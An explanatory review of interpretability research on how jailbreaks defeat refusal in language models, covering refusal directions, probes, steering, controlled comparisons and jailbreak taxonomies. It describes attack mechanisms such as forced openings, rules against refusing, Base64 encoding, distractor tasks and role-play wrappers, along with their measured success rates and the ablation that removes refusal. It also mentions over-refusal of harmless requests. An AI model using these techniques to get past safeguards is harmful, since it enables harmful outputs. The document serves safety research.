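# Controlled comparisons in research on how jailbreaks work inside language models

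## What is compared, and how a comparison can mislead

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that gets a language model to provide harmful material it would refuse to provide if asked directly. To learn why jailbreaks work, researchers often run a model on two sets of prompts, record the numbers it computes internally on each, and treat the difference as evidence about refusal. But that difference reflects every way the two sets differ. If the harmful prompts are also longer than the harmless ones and more often phrased as commands, the difference reflects length and phrasing as well as harm, and researchers can't tell from it alone how much each contributes.

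*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) describes conflicting conclusions that researchers have drawn from such comparisons. Several studies conclude that jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Others conclude that a jailbreak can block refusal while leaving that signal in place. Kumar and Ahuja cite an experiment in which Zou and colleagues found the signal intact in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies did not all compare the same sets of prompts or measure the signal at the same tokens.

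### Refusal, jailbreaks and wrappers

A newly pretrained model continues text and has little tendency to refuse anything. Developers then fine-tune it on dialogue, and part of that training rewards it for declining harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting model as one that follows harmless instructions and refuses harmful ones. The training also causes over-refusal, where a model declines some harmless requests, such as explaining how to kill a Python process, a routine computing task.

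Experimenters usually count refusals by searching answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". An answer without such a phrase may still contain nothing harmful, so many experimenters also have a second model judge the content. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that this second model marks as having produced the harmful content.

A plain request is the question with no jailbreak applied. A wrapper is whatever the jailbreak adds to the request or changes about it, such as a fictional persona, a translation, an encoding, or a string of apparent gibberish found by an optimisation program. One technique, prefilling, leaves the user's prompt unchanged and forces the opening words of the model's answer, which makes it a useful test case later.

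### Activations and where to read them

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model used throughout this research, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. Researchers need models whose weights are public because commercial chat services do not expose activations.

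Nearly all the models studied are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector at any layer as the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have contributed. Those contributions come from attention, which moves information between tokens, and from feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can add something to it or subtract something from it, and every later layer then receives the altered vector.

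A prompt of a hundred tokens yields a hundred activations per layer, so researchers have to choose which to compare. Attention in these models runs in one direction, so a token's activation can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Only the tokens at the end of the prompt have access to the whole request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues note in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that reading the last token is therefore the convention, but "last" is ambiguous. A chat model receives the user's words inside a chat template, fixed marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. "Last" can mean the last token of the instruction, just before the closing markers, or the last token of the full prompt, at the end of those markers.

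When Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens, models sometimes stopped refusing the same harmful prompt, which suggests that part of what produces a refusal happens at those tokens. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) gives a reason to expect this. In an ordinary chat model, the first generated token already belongs to the answer ("Sorry" or "Sure"), so whatever determines whether the model refuses has to happen by the boundary between prompt and response. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering. In four of them, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the outcome varied much less once they fixed a particular chain of thought, so measurements at the boundary are less reliable for such models.

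Papers don't name these positions consistently, which makes them harder to compare than they look. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) say in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that they read the last instruction token, but they mean the tag that closes the instruction. Zhao and colleagues would count that tag as part of the template.

Wrappers further complicate the choice of which token to read. If a wrapper puts text after the request, the last token of the instruction is no longer the end of the request, so reading there compares a plain prompt and its wrapped version at different words. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, treat this as a source of error in its own right. They insert a short, fixed set of vectors before the user's text and measure how strongly the final token attends to it, which gives every prompt a common reference point. Chowdhury, Chang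 and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, use a simpler method. They average over all the tokens of the request, wherever the wrapper has put it, and separately over the template tokens that open the model's turn.

### Directions, probes and interventions

The commonest way to summarise a comparison is the difference of means. Take n harmful prompts with activations x₁ to xₙ and m harmless prompts with activations y₁ to yₘ, all from the same layer and position. Then

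r = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n − (y₁ + … + yₘ)/m

The vector r points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction this way, with 128 prompts in each group.

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

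cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Intermediate values are easy to misread as showing more or less similarity than they do. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so 0.3 is far more than chance would give, though real activations are not random vectors and tend to share some common component. But the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other is the squared cosine, which is only 9% for a cosine of 0.3.

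A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, for example, Kwon (2026) fitted a logistic regression to the activation at the last prompt token. The harmful examples came from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Kwon's probe reached at least 0.990 on each of four small models.

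Probes and differences of means only describe activations, whereas steering, ablation and activation patching change them. In steering, the experimenter adds a direction to the residual stream or subtracts it while the model runs, then observes the effect on its answers. Ablation removes from each activation its component along the direction. Activation patching overwrites an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from another.

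### A confound in two coordinates

Suppose activations had two coordinates, the first for harm and the second for phrasing. Harmful prompts average (4, 3). A researcher compares them with harmless prompts from an unrelated collection, which average (0, −1). The difference of means is (4, 4), which reflects phrasing as much as harm. If the harmless prompts had been phrased like the harmful ones, they would have averaged (0, 3), and the difference would have been (4, 0), which reflects only harm. Phrasing is a confound in the first comparison, meaning an unintended difference between the groups that could produce the result the researcher attributes to the intended difference. The cosine between the confounded direction and the clean one is 0.71, high enough that a reader might take them for the same direction.

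The mistake can go unnoticed through a good deal of testing. Scoring each prompt along (4, 4) amounts to adding its two coordinates. Harmful prompts average 7 and the unrelated harmless ones average −1, so a cutoff halfway between, at 3, may separate them almost perfectly. But harmless prompts with matched phrasing average exactly 3, so the classifier will flag roughly half of them.

Interventions do not reveal the problem either. Adding (4, 4) to the unrelated harmless average gives (4, 3), which is the harmful average, so the model should start refusing whether its refusals depend on harm, on phrasing or on both. Ablating the direction turns both averages into (0.5, −0.5), so refusal of harmful requests should fall in all three cases too. Steering along phrasing alone, with (0, 4), would help, as would choosing better harmless prompts.

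Researchers usually improve the harmless prompts by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that is as similar as possible in other respects. Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question into a harmless one that kept most of the words and the sentence structure. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote the harmless requests by hand, preserving topic, grammatical form and the kind of output requested. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses minimal edits to remove whatever triggered the refusal. Matching reduces the confound but cannot eliminate it, because making a request harmless requires changing some of its words, and those words then differ between the groups whenever harm does.

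Another approach is to vary the suspected confound deliberately. Kwon sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they contained alarming words, with 120 prompts in each of the four groups, and ran them on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model refused every harmful prompt, alarming or not. Among harmless prompts, it refused 59% of the alarming ones and 8% of the calm ones. Refusal in this model evidently depends mostly on harm and somewhat on wording. The size of the wording effect is doubtful, though, because all the alarming harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set of safe questions written to sound dangerous, and all the calm ones came from Alpaca. The test also could not detect whether alarming words increase refusal of harmful prompts, because the model already refused all the calm ones. On SmolLM2, which refuses less readily, alarming words raised refusal of harmful prompts from 59% to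 66%.

The exercise led Kwon to withdraw an earlier finding. Using XSTest alone, Kwon had found a cosine of only about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, and had concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. But when harm and refusal don't match on XSTest, it is largely because models refuse harmless questions that sound bad, so the supposed refusal direction was partly a direction for alarming wording.

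### The four cells

A jailbreak wrapper changes a prompt a lot, mostly in ways unrelated to harm. It adds length, odd formatting and perhaps a fictional setting, and all of these affect a comparison between wrapped harmful requests and plain ones. The remedy is to put the same wrappers around harmless requests too, which gives four groups: plain harmful, wrapped harmful, plain harmless and wrapped harmless. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) provides all four, calling plain requests "vanilla" and wrapped ones "adversarial". It includes 82,728 wrapped harmful requests and 78,706 wrapped harmless ones, which resemble jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful.

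Continue the two-coordinate example with the matched harmless prompts, and suppose a wrapper produces these averages:

| | Plain | Wrapped | Wrapped − plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 3) | (1, 8) | (−3, 5) |
| Harmless | (0, 3) | (−1, 8) | (−1, 5) |
| Harmful − harmless | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |

The harmful row on its own suggests that the wrapper mainly changes phrasing and also takes 3 off the harm coordinate. Some of this happens to every request that goes into the wrapper, and the harmless row measures how much. Subtracting it leaves what the wrapper does to harmful requests in particular:

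(wrapped harmful − plain harmful) − (wrapped harmless − plain harmless)

This is a difference-in-differences, equal here to (−2, 0). The subtraction cancels the phrasing and a third of the apparent loss of harm. Working down the columns gives the same result, because the gap between harmful and harmless is (4, 0) for plain requests and (2, 0) for wrapped ones.

Luo and colleagues did this calculation with a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wrapping lowered the score by an average of 0.094 across all requests, harmful and harmless. The difference-in-differences was −0.257, with a 95% interval from −0.359 to −0.158. Together, these figures imply that wrapping lowered the score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of harmless ones by about 0.03. The overall average therefore understated the drop for harmful requests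 by more than half.

Chowdhury and colleagues used the four cells to build an intervention. They took the gap between harmful and harmless requests in plain form, subtracted the same gap in wrapped form, and added the result to the activations of wrapped harmful requests to see whether refusal returned. This result is the difference-in-differences with its sign reversed. The second factor can also be safety training instead of a wrapper. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) compares a model before and after safety training and subtracts the change on harmless prompts from the change on harmful ones.

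The subtraction cancels only effects that shift both groups equally. If a wrapper confuses the model more on long requests and the harmful requests happen to be longer, the result will still include part of that effect, so the requests in the four cells still need to be matched. Behavioural measures can also mislead. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that four models refused between 91% and 99% of encoded harmful requests. A model that refused every encoded request would score just as well, so encoded harmless requests are needed to detect indiscriminate refusal. Refusal of the harmless requests did rise toward the same level when they were encoded. The gap may have narrowed because the encoding erases the difference between the two kinds of request, or because the harmful rate was near 100% and had little room to rise while the harmless rate caught up. The experiment could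 not distinguish these explanations with a yes-or-no measure of refusal and 100 prompts per cell.

### Claims about groups, behaviour and jailbreaks

Even a well-controlled comparison can support several different conclusions, and the literature tends to shift between them. The weakest is that a classifier can use activations to tell two groups of prompts apart. A stronger one is that changing activations along some direction changes how often the model refuses. A still stronger one is that a particular jailbreak works through that direction, meaning that its wrapper shifts activations along the direction and that this shift stops the model from refusing.

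Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show what each kind of evidence can support. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that influences both the activations and the answer. In Kwon's results, the harm probe was close to perfect, but steering along the same direction was imprecise. At its best setting, steering raised refusal of harmful requests under a prefill attack to 83%, but the model then also refused 40% of harmless ones.

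An intervention that does change refusal is stronger evidence, but only if an irrelevant intervention of the same size has less effect. When Ball and colleagues subtracted a random vector from the activations of jailbreaks that had all succeeded, the success rate fell to between 57% and 71%, depending on the model, because noise disrupts an answer. Their jailbreak vectors lowered it much further. Kwon overwrote the activation at the start of a prefilled answer with the average activation of harmful prompts, and refusal returned in 100% of cases. Overwriting it with the average activation of harmless prompts also restored refusal in 100% of cases. Without this second result, the first would have looked like proof that the harm signal restores refusal.

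Passing such a control does not show that a direction is the only structure that steers refusal, or that it fully explains how the model represents refusal, as Barez and colleagues point out. Joshi and colleagues add that success under the tested conditions does not justify conclusions about new jailbreaks.

Evidence that a jailbreak works through a direction has to link the wrapper's shift along that direction to the lost refusal. Luo and colleagues found that low harmfulness scores went with success, but the wrapper's lowering of the score did little to explain that success. Wrapping lowered the scores of harmful requests, and the 27 wrapped requests that succeeded on Llama tended to score lower than the 73 that failed. Those results would fit a wrapper that succeeds by hiding harm, but the harmful requests that succeeded with no wrapper also had lower scores than those that failed. Among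 the requests that Llama refused when plain, the size of the drop in score poorly predicted which ones the wrapper would unlock, with an AUROC of 0.421, close to chance.

A prefilling attack forces the opening words of the model's reply. These words come after the prompt, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the attack leaves every activation over the prompt unchanged. Kwon's harm probe is applied to the last prompt token and therefore gives the same score with and without the attack, yet refusal of harmful requests on Qwen2.5-1.5B falls from 100% to 3%. The harm direction may still influence refusal in general, but this jailbreak cannot work by changing the prompt's activations along that direction.

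Researchers can also study one jailbreak prompt at a time. Kumar and Ahuja take a successful jailbreak and replace parts of its activations with those from the plain request, which the model had refused, looking for the fewest changes that restore the refusal. On a Llama chat model, about six changes were enough on average. Joshi and colleagues hold that such evidence supports the claim that those changes would have produced a refusal on that run. Extending the claim to other prompts also requires an account of how the model's parts depend on one another.

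## How jailbreak prompts are sorted by technique

Jailbreaks for ChatGPT began spreading on social media soon after its release in late 2022. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) was an early attempt to explain why such different prompts all worked. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which are now several generations old, but later schemes for sorting jailbreaks still refer to its categories. It also tested its explanations with controls that researchers can reuse in activation studies.

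### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, a forced opening, or "prefix injection", asks the model to start its answer with an agreeable phrase. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. After that phrase, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, and pretraining has taught the model to produce likely ones.

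Prompts that forbid apologies, disclaimers and common refusal words exploit the same conflict by making the usual first words of a refusal less likely. Wei and colleagues also include limits on style, such as a ban on long words, because a standard refusal in formal prose would break the rule. They explain role-play prompts by the same conflict. The best known, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), gives long instructions for playing a character and requires a fixed tag at the start of the answer.

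The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn skills that safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form. Wei and colleagues give the same explanation for ciphers, Morse code, translation, sensitive words split into pieces and requests for unusual output formats. They also include distractor tasks in this category. These are prompts that make several unrelated requests and hide the harmful one among them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the scheme based on which domains of language a model's training covers.

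Both explanations concern training, but Wei and colleagues could only prompt these commercial models and read the answers. They call their evidence for the two failure modes indirect. When a model answers a harmful request written in Base64, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model missed the harm or detected it and answered anyway.

### Controls that remove the working ingredient

The main experiment used 32 harmful requests drawn from red-teaming at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Wei and colleagues read every answer and marked it as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic, or unclear. For forced openings and rules against refusing, they also tried a variant that keeps the general shape of the wrapper but lacks the part they thought made it work. They replaced the agreeable opening with "Hello!" and the rules against refusing with rules that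 encourage apologies and disclaimers. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer. Its last two rows cover two separate distractor attacks.

| | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Forced agreeable opening | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Neutral greeting instead | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Rules against refusing | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
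| Rules inverted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distractor tasks | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| One distractor task, then withdrawn | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

On GPT-4, the agreeable opening worked on seven of the 32 requests and the greeting on two. This suggests that the content of the opening matters, not just being told how to begin. But the difference is only five requests, and even if both of the greeting's successes were among the seven, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. On Claude, the agreeable opening never worked, so there was no effect to compare with the greeting's.

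The evidence on rules against refusing is firmer. GPT-4 gave eight harmful answers with the rules and none with the rules inverted. Inverting the rules does more than remove them, since telling a model to consider apologising may itself encourage refusal. This extra effect hardly matters here, because GPT-4 gave only one harmful answer to the plain requests, so the inverted rules had almost nothing to prevent.

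The two distractor attacks are not another such pair, because Wei and colleagues list the second as an attack in its own right. The first sets three tasks and puts the harmful request inside the second task. The second attack sets one unrelated task, makes the harmful request openly and then withdraws the unrelated task. The prompts differ in the number of tasks, the position of the request and whether the distraction still applies. Any of these differences could explain why the first attack worked on 14 requests on GPT-4 and the second on six. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were eight and six.

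Wei and colleagues tested the two parts of the Base64 attack separately on GPT-4. The full attack, which encodes the request and asks for an encoded answer, worked on 11 requests. Encoding only the request worked on three and encoding only the answer on two, compared with one for plain requests. If the two effects simply added, the full attack would have worked on about four. They infer that what the model has already written influences whether it refuses, which forced openings also exploit. So the Base64 attack, which they class under mismatched generalisation, seems to depend partly on how the answer begins.

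Researchers now build similar controls for models that accept images. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak* (2026) examines an attack that writes the harmful instruction inside a picture. One experiment keeps the tile containing the instruction the same and varies the rest of the picture, using solid colour, random photographs or scenes related to the request, so differences in success must come from the surroundings. Another pairs a plain harmful request with an unrelated, harmless image. Success stays low with or without the image, so adding a picture doesn't by itself explain why the attack works.

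### A harmless question in every wrapper

A model may give few harmful answers because it detected the harm or because it couldn't follow the jailbreak wrapper. To help tell these apart, Wei and colleagues put a harmless question, whose answer is "unicorn", into each wrapper and recorded whether each model answered correctly.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to only one of the 32 Base64 requests, evidently because it couldn't read the encoding well enough, so the result is not strong evidence of good safety training. It gave unclear answers to 91% of the requests and also failed the unicorn question in Base64. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it could read the encoding.

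Claude v1.3 failed the unicorn question for a different reason. When requests were wrapped in AIM, a popular role-play jailbreak, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 75% of them and Claude gave none. But Claude also refused the harmless unicorn question inside AIM, so it was apparently reacting to the wrapper. An activation study that took those refusals as evidence of how Claude detects harmful requests would probably be measuring its reaction to AIM instead.

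One control question per wrapper can't reliably show whether a model can follow that wrapper. Claude failed the Base64 version of the question, yet it gave harmful answers to 12 of the 32 Base64 requests. A large set of harmless requests in the same wrapper gives a better estimate of this ability and also provides the activations needed for a difference-in-differences comparison.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models on 264 hazardous requests, with and without jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the overall share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three models gave fewer unsafe answers with them. Maple and colleagues suggest that these three models may be robust, may have misunderstood the jailbreak prompts, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. They also note that errors by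 the automated judges could be responsible. Putting harmless requests in the same jailbreak prompts would help separate these explanations.

### What later schemes sort on

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they get past a model's safeguards: impersonation and fiction, claims of special privileges, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals and data poisoning. Data poisoning here means planting misleading material in the conversation, although the term usually refers to corrupting a model's training data. The researchers refined the scheme using 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, in which 48 students attacked the model Minerva-7B.

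*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) uses jailbreak prompts to test filters, the separate systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. It groups 13 techniques into three categories by how the prompts are generated. The first category is obfuscation, where short scripts produce most of the prompts. The second is psychological techniques, such as personas and appeals to authority, where a language model invents a scenario that makes the request seem plausible. Techniques in the third category surround the request with harmless material. The paper leaves out attacks that search for a prompt that works against one particular model, because the resulting prompt is tied to that model.

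The dataset suits activation studies because it applies the techniques to shared base requests and because 100 of the 720 base requests are harmless. But sorting prompts by how they are generated can introduce a confound. The same language model writes the scenarios for all the psychological techniques, so activations on those prompts may be similar partly because of that model's style.

The three schemes place some common techniques quite differently:

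| Technique | Wei and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Waibl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona | Competing objectives | Impersonation and fiction | Psychological hacking |
| Forced opening | Competing objectives | Conflicting goals | Not included |
| Rules against refusing | Competing objectives | Conflicting goals | Not included |
| Encoding | Mismatched generalisation | Obfuscation | Obfuscation |
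| Distractor tasks | Mismatched generalisation | Cognitive overload | Semantic and structural manipulation |

Two researchers who average the activations within each category could get different directions from the same prompts if one puts role-play and forced openings in one category and the other separates them.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, classify the ingredients of prompts instead of whole prompts. They call each ingredient a primitive and a combination of primitives a composite. A variant is a composite with every detail filled in, such as the choice of file format, and is what they send to a model. The primitives include 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, and 21 augmentations, such as a persona or rules against refusing, which support it. Another 17 transformations change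 the request's form, for example by encoding it, and six follow-ups are fixed messages to send after the model's first reply.

These 67 primitives allow more than 100 million variants, even if each variant uses at most one transformation. Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random variants and 500 designed by experts, then estimated how much each primitive raised or lowered the success rate. Some of the primitives in the random variants made little difference or reduced success, so finding a primitive in a successful jailbreak is poor evidence that it contributed.

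Maple and colleagues give each attack a single label, for its dominant mechanism. Their scheme has four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Using a single label makes it easy to see which mechanisms a benchmark covers, and different people can apply the rules consistently. The scheme is less suited to activation studies, because the label omits everything else in the prompt.

The broadest comparison of these schemes comes from research on prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Many prompt injection techniques also appear in jailbreaks. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), collected 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes, including those of Wei, Giarrusso and Maple. They found that 779 describe how the attack text is constructed, while the other 709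 cover matters such as the attacker's goal, how the text reaches the model or how the attacker found the text.

An attacker's intent is a particularly poor guide to how the attack works. *SoK* (2026), a separate survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, sorts them by intent and cautions that methods with the same label can work very differently.

Damianakis and Psounis propose six classes of jailbreak prompt, based on which part of the text an attacker changes while keeping the request the same. The parts are the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reasons for complying, the situation the model is told to imagine, and the required form of the response. They classify personas under the imagined situation and rules against refusing under the form of the response. All the earlier categories fit into these six classes, but Damianakis and Psounis call the scheme a working approximation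 and expect to revise it.

### What an activation study needs from a label

Most attacks need more than one label. Damianakis and Psounis found that the median template in 13 prompt-injection benchmarks combines two classes and three techniques, and that only 38% of templates belong to a single class. The proportions may differ for jailbreaks, because the study excluded most jailbreak datasets. Giarrusso and colleagues also gave most of their dialogues several labels. Their counts by family add up to 330 for only 185 successful dialogues, because a dialogue that combined role-play with a forced opening, for example, counts toward both families. Readers can't tell from these counts which of the two was responsible for the success.

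A label should also identify the words it applies to. Activations belong to particular tokens, so a researcher who knows only that a prompt contains a persona and an encoded request can't tell which activations to compare. Damianakis and Psounis attach each label to the shortest stretch of text that makes the relevant change. A language model did the labelling and had to quote the words it relied on. On a sample of 300 prompts, its labels closely matched those of one author, with F1 scores of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. F1 penalises both missed and spurious labels.

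Even an accurate description of a prompt's wording may be a poor guide to what happens inside the model. GCG, an optimisation program, searches for a meaningless string that gets the model to open its answer with agreement. Damianakis and Psounis class the string as obfuscation because of how it looks, but the program selects it for having the same effect as a forced opening. Attacks with the same label can also act on the model at different points. Prefilling and the attack that Wei and colleagues tested are both forced openings. Prefilling leaves the activations over the prompt unchanged, whereas Wei and colleagues put an instruction in the user's message, which can change those activations.

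Another risk is that prompts with the same label may share a source. Damianakis and Psounis grouped attack templates by the vectors that a separate text-embedding model produced for them. Within one benchmark, two templates with the same techniques landed in the same cluster 98% of the time, against 39% for templates with different techniques. Across benchmarks, templates with identical techniques shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, well below the 15% for random pairs. Differences in wording between benchmarks outweighed the similarity in technique. These vectors don't show how a chat model processes an attack. But if a researcher takes role-play prompts from one dataset and encoded prompts from another, activations that appear to cluster by technique may instead cluster by dataset.

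A dataset needs to record the topic of each request separately from the jailbreak technique. Maple and colleagues treat type of harm and type of attack separately, and use the same number of requests for each type of harm. In a less balanced collection, role-play prompts might mostly concern weapons and encoded prompts mostly fraud, so a difference of means between the techniques would partly reflect the topics. Topic can also distort behavioural results. In the dialogues that Giarrusso and colleagues collected, 48% of attempts succeeded on one of the nine tasks, which was to get the model to break an arbitrary restriction. A technique that students used often on that task would look more effective than it was.

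Each prompt's outcome also needs a separate label, with more than two possible values. When Wei and colleagues encoded their requests in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, GPT-4 refused seven, answered five harmfully and gave unclear answers to the remaining 20. Averaging activations over all 32 would mostly reflect prompts that the model may have misread. Keeping only the successes would mean comparing techniques on different sets of requests. The forced opening succeeded on seven of the 32, while the strongest combination of techniques succeeded on 30. If those seven requests were unusually mild, a difference in activations between the two groups could reflect severity as well as technique. The same care is needed when testing whether a probe trained on one technique works on another.

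### Taking a role-play wrapper apart

Attacks that combined techniques were the most effective in the experiments that Wei and colleagues ran. One of them joined a forced opening, rules against refusing and Base64, and it worked on 21 of the 32 requests on Claude v1.3. Used alone, the forced opening worked on none, the rules on five and Base64 on 12, for a total of 17. Wei and colleagues did not test the combination with one part missing, so their results don't show whether the forced opening contributed.

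Chowdhury and colleagues ran this kind of test on role-play. They divided each of four wrappers into a persona, a scenario and a suffix that gives the task, the rules and the answer format. They then tested all eight combinations of these parts on the same requests, without changing the wording or order of the parts they kept. The results below are averaged over four models, two sets of requests and all four wrappers.

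| Part added | Parts already present | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Scenario | 53.7 points |
| Scenario | Suffix | 38.4 points |
| Persona | Scenario and suffix | 12.4 points |

Most catalogues would label the complete wrapper as role-play or impersonation. A researcher relying on that label might compare wrapped requests with plain ones and attribute the change in behaviour, and any change in activations, to the persona. Yet the scenario and suffix together must have produced harmful answers at least 53.7% of the time without a persona, because adding the suffix raised the rate by that much. It also follows from the figures that the suffix alone produced harmful answers at a rate 15.3 percentage points higher than the scenario alone. The most effective part of these role-play jailbreaks, at least when there was no persona, was therefore a set of instructions about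 how to answer. The schemes of Wei and Giarrusso would group many such instructions with forced openings and rules against refusing.

The label can also mislead about where in the model a jailbreak acts. Chowdhury and colleagues tested prompts without a persona on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replacing activations with those from the same prompt minus one part of the wrapper. When they left out the scenario, replacing the outputs of three attention heads in block 15 cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points. When they left out the suffix, the largest reduction, 33.3 points, came from patching an earlier feed-forward block. A jailbreak vector from the complete wrapper would combine both effects. If that vector resembled one for rules against refusing, a researcher might conclude that playing a character and suppressing refusals work through the same mechanism, when the role-play prompts may simply have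 contained similar rules.

Chowdhury and colleagues treat the suffix as a single unit, so their experiment can't show whether the suffix's effect comes from its rules, its description of the task or its instructions about the answer's form. Finding out would require testing more combinations, with the suffix divided into those parts.

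## Harmful against harmless prompts and the single refusal direction

The most widely used comparison in this research is between plain harmful requests and plain harmless ones, with no jailbreak involved. Researchers run a model on both sets, take the difference between the mean activations, and call the result the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues established this method in 2024 on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Papers from 2026 still take prompts from the same sources, and some reuse the exact prompt sets.

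### The two sets of prompts

Arditi and colleagues computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, three collections of requests that a safe model should refuse, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. To choose between candidate directions, they used 32 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark, and 32 harmless prompts from Alpaca. They then tested the chosen direction on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. No prompt appears in more than one of these sets.

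The harmful requests come from a different source at each stage, which guards against a direction that works on only one benchmark. The harmless requests always come from Alpaca, so these tests can't show how the direction works on other kinds of harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues also filtered the validation and test prompts by how each model responded. Most models begin nearly all their refusals with the same one or two tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If P is the total probability that a model gives those tokens as its first word, the refusal score is

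log(P / (1 − P))

which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. They dropped harmful prompts with a negative score and harmless prompts with a positive one. This makes changes in refusal easy to measure, but it discards harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Those are the prompts that could show whether a direction follows harm or refusal.

### Choosing one direction from many

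Arditi and colleagues computed a separate difference of means, r, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidates. They gave each candidate three scores on the validation prompts:

- the average refusal score on harmful prompts when they ablate the candidate, which should be low;
- the average refusal score on harmless prompts when they add the candidate, which must be above 0;
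- the change in the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts when they ablate the candidate, measured as KL divergence, which must be below 0.1. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might work simply by blocking the word "I". Of the candidates that passed, they kept the one with the lowest score under ablation. The table shows the result for five models.

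| Model | Layer | Refusal score, harmful prompts, direction ablated | Refusal score, harmless prompts, direction added | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | −12.2 | 6.9 | 0.091 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | −4.6 | 5.2 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | −9.7 | 7.7 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | −7.8 | 0.1 | 0.021 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | −4.2 | 1.9 | 0.034 |

A score of −9.7 corresponds to a refusal probability of about 1 in 17,000, and a score of 0.1 to slightly more than one half. Adding the direction to Llama-3 70B therefore only just met the requirement. The best layer ranges from about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B to more than three-quarters of the way through Qwen 72B.

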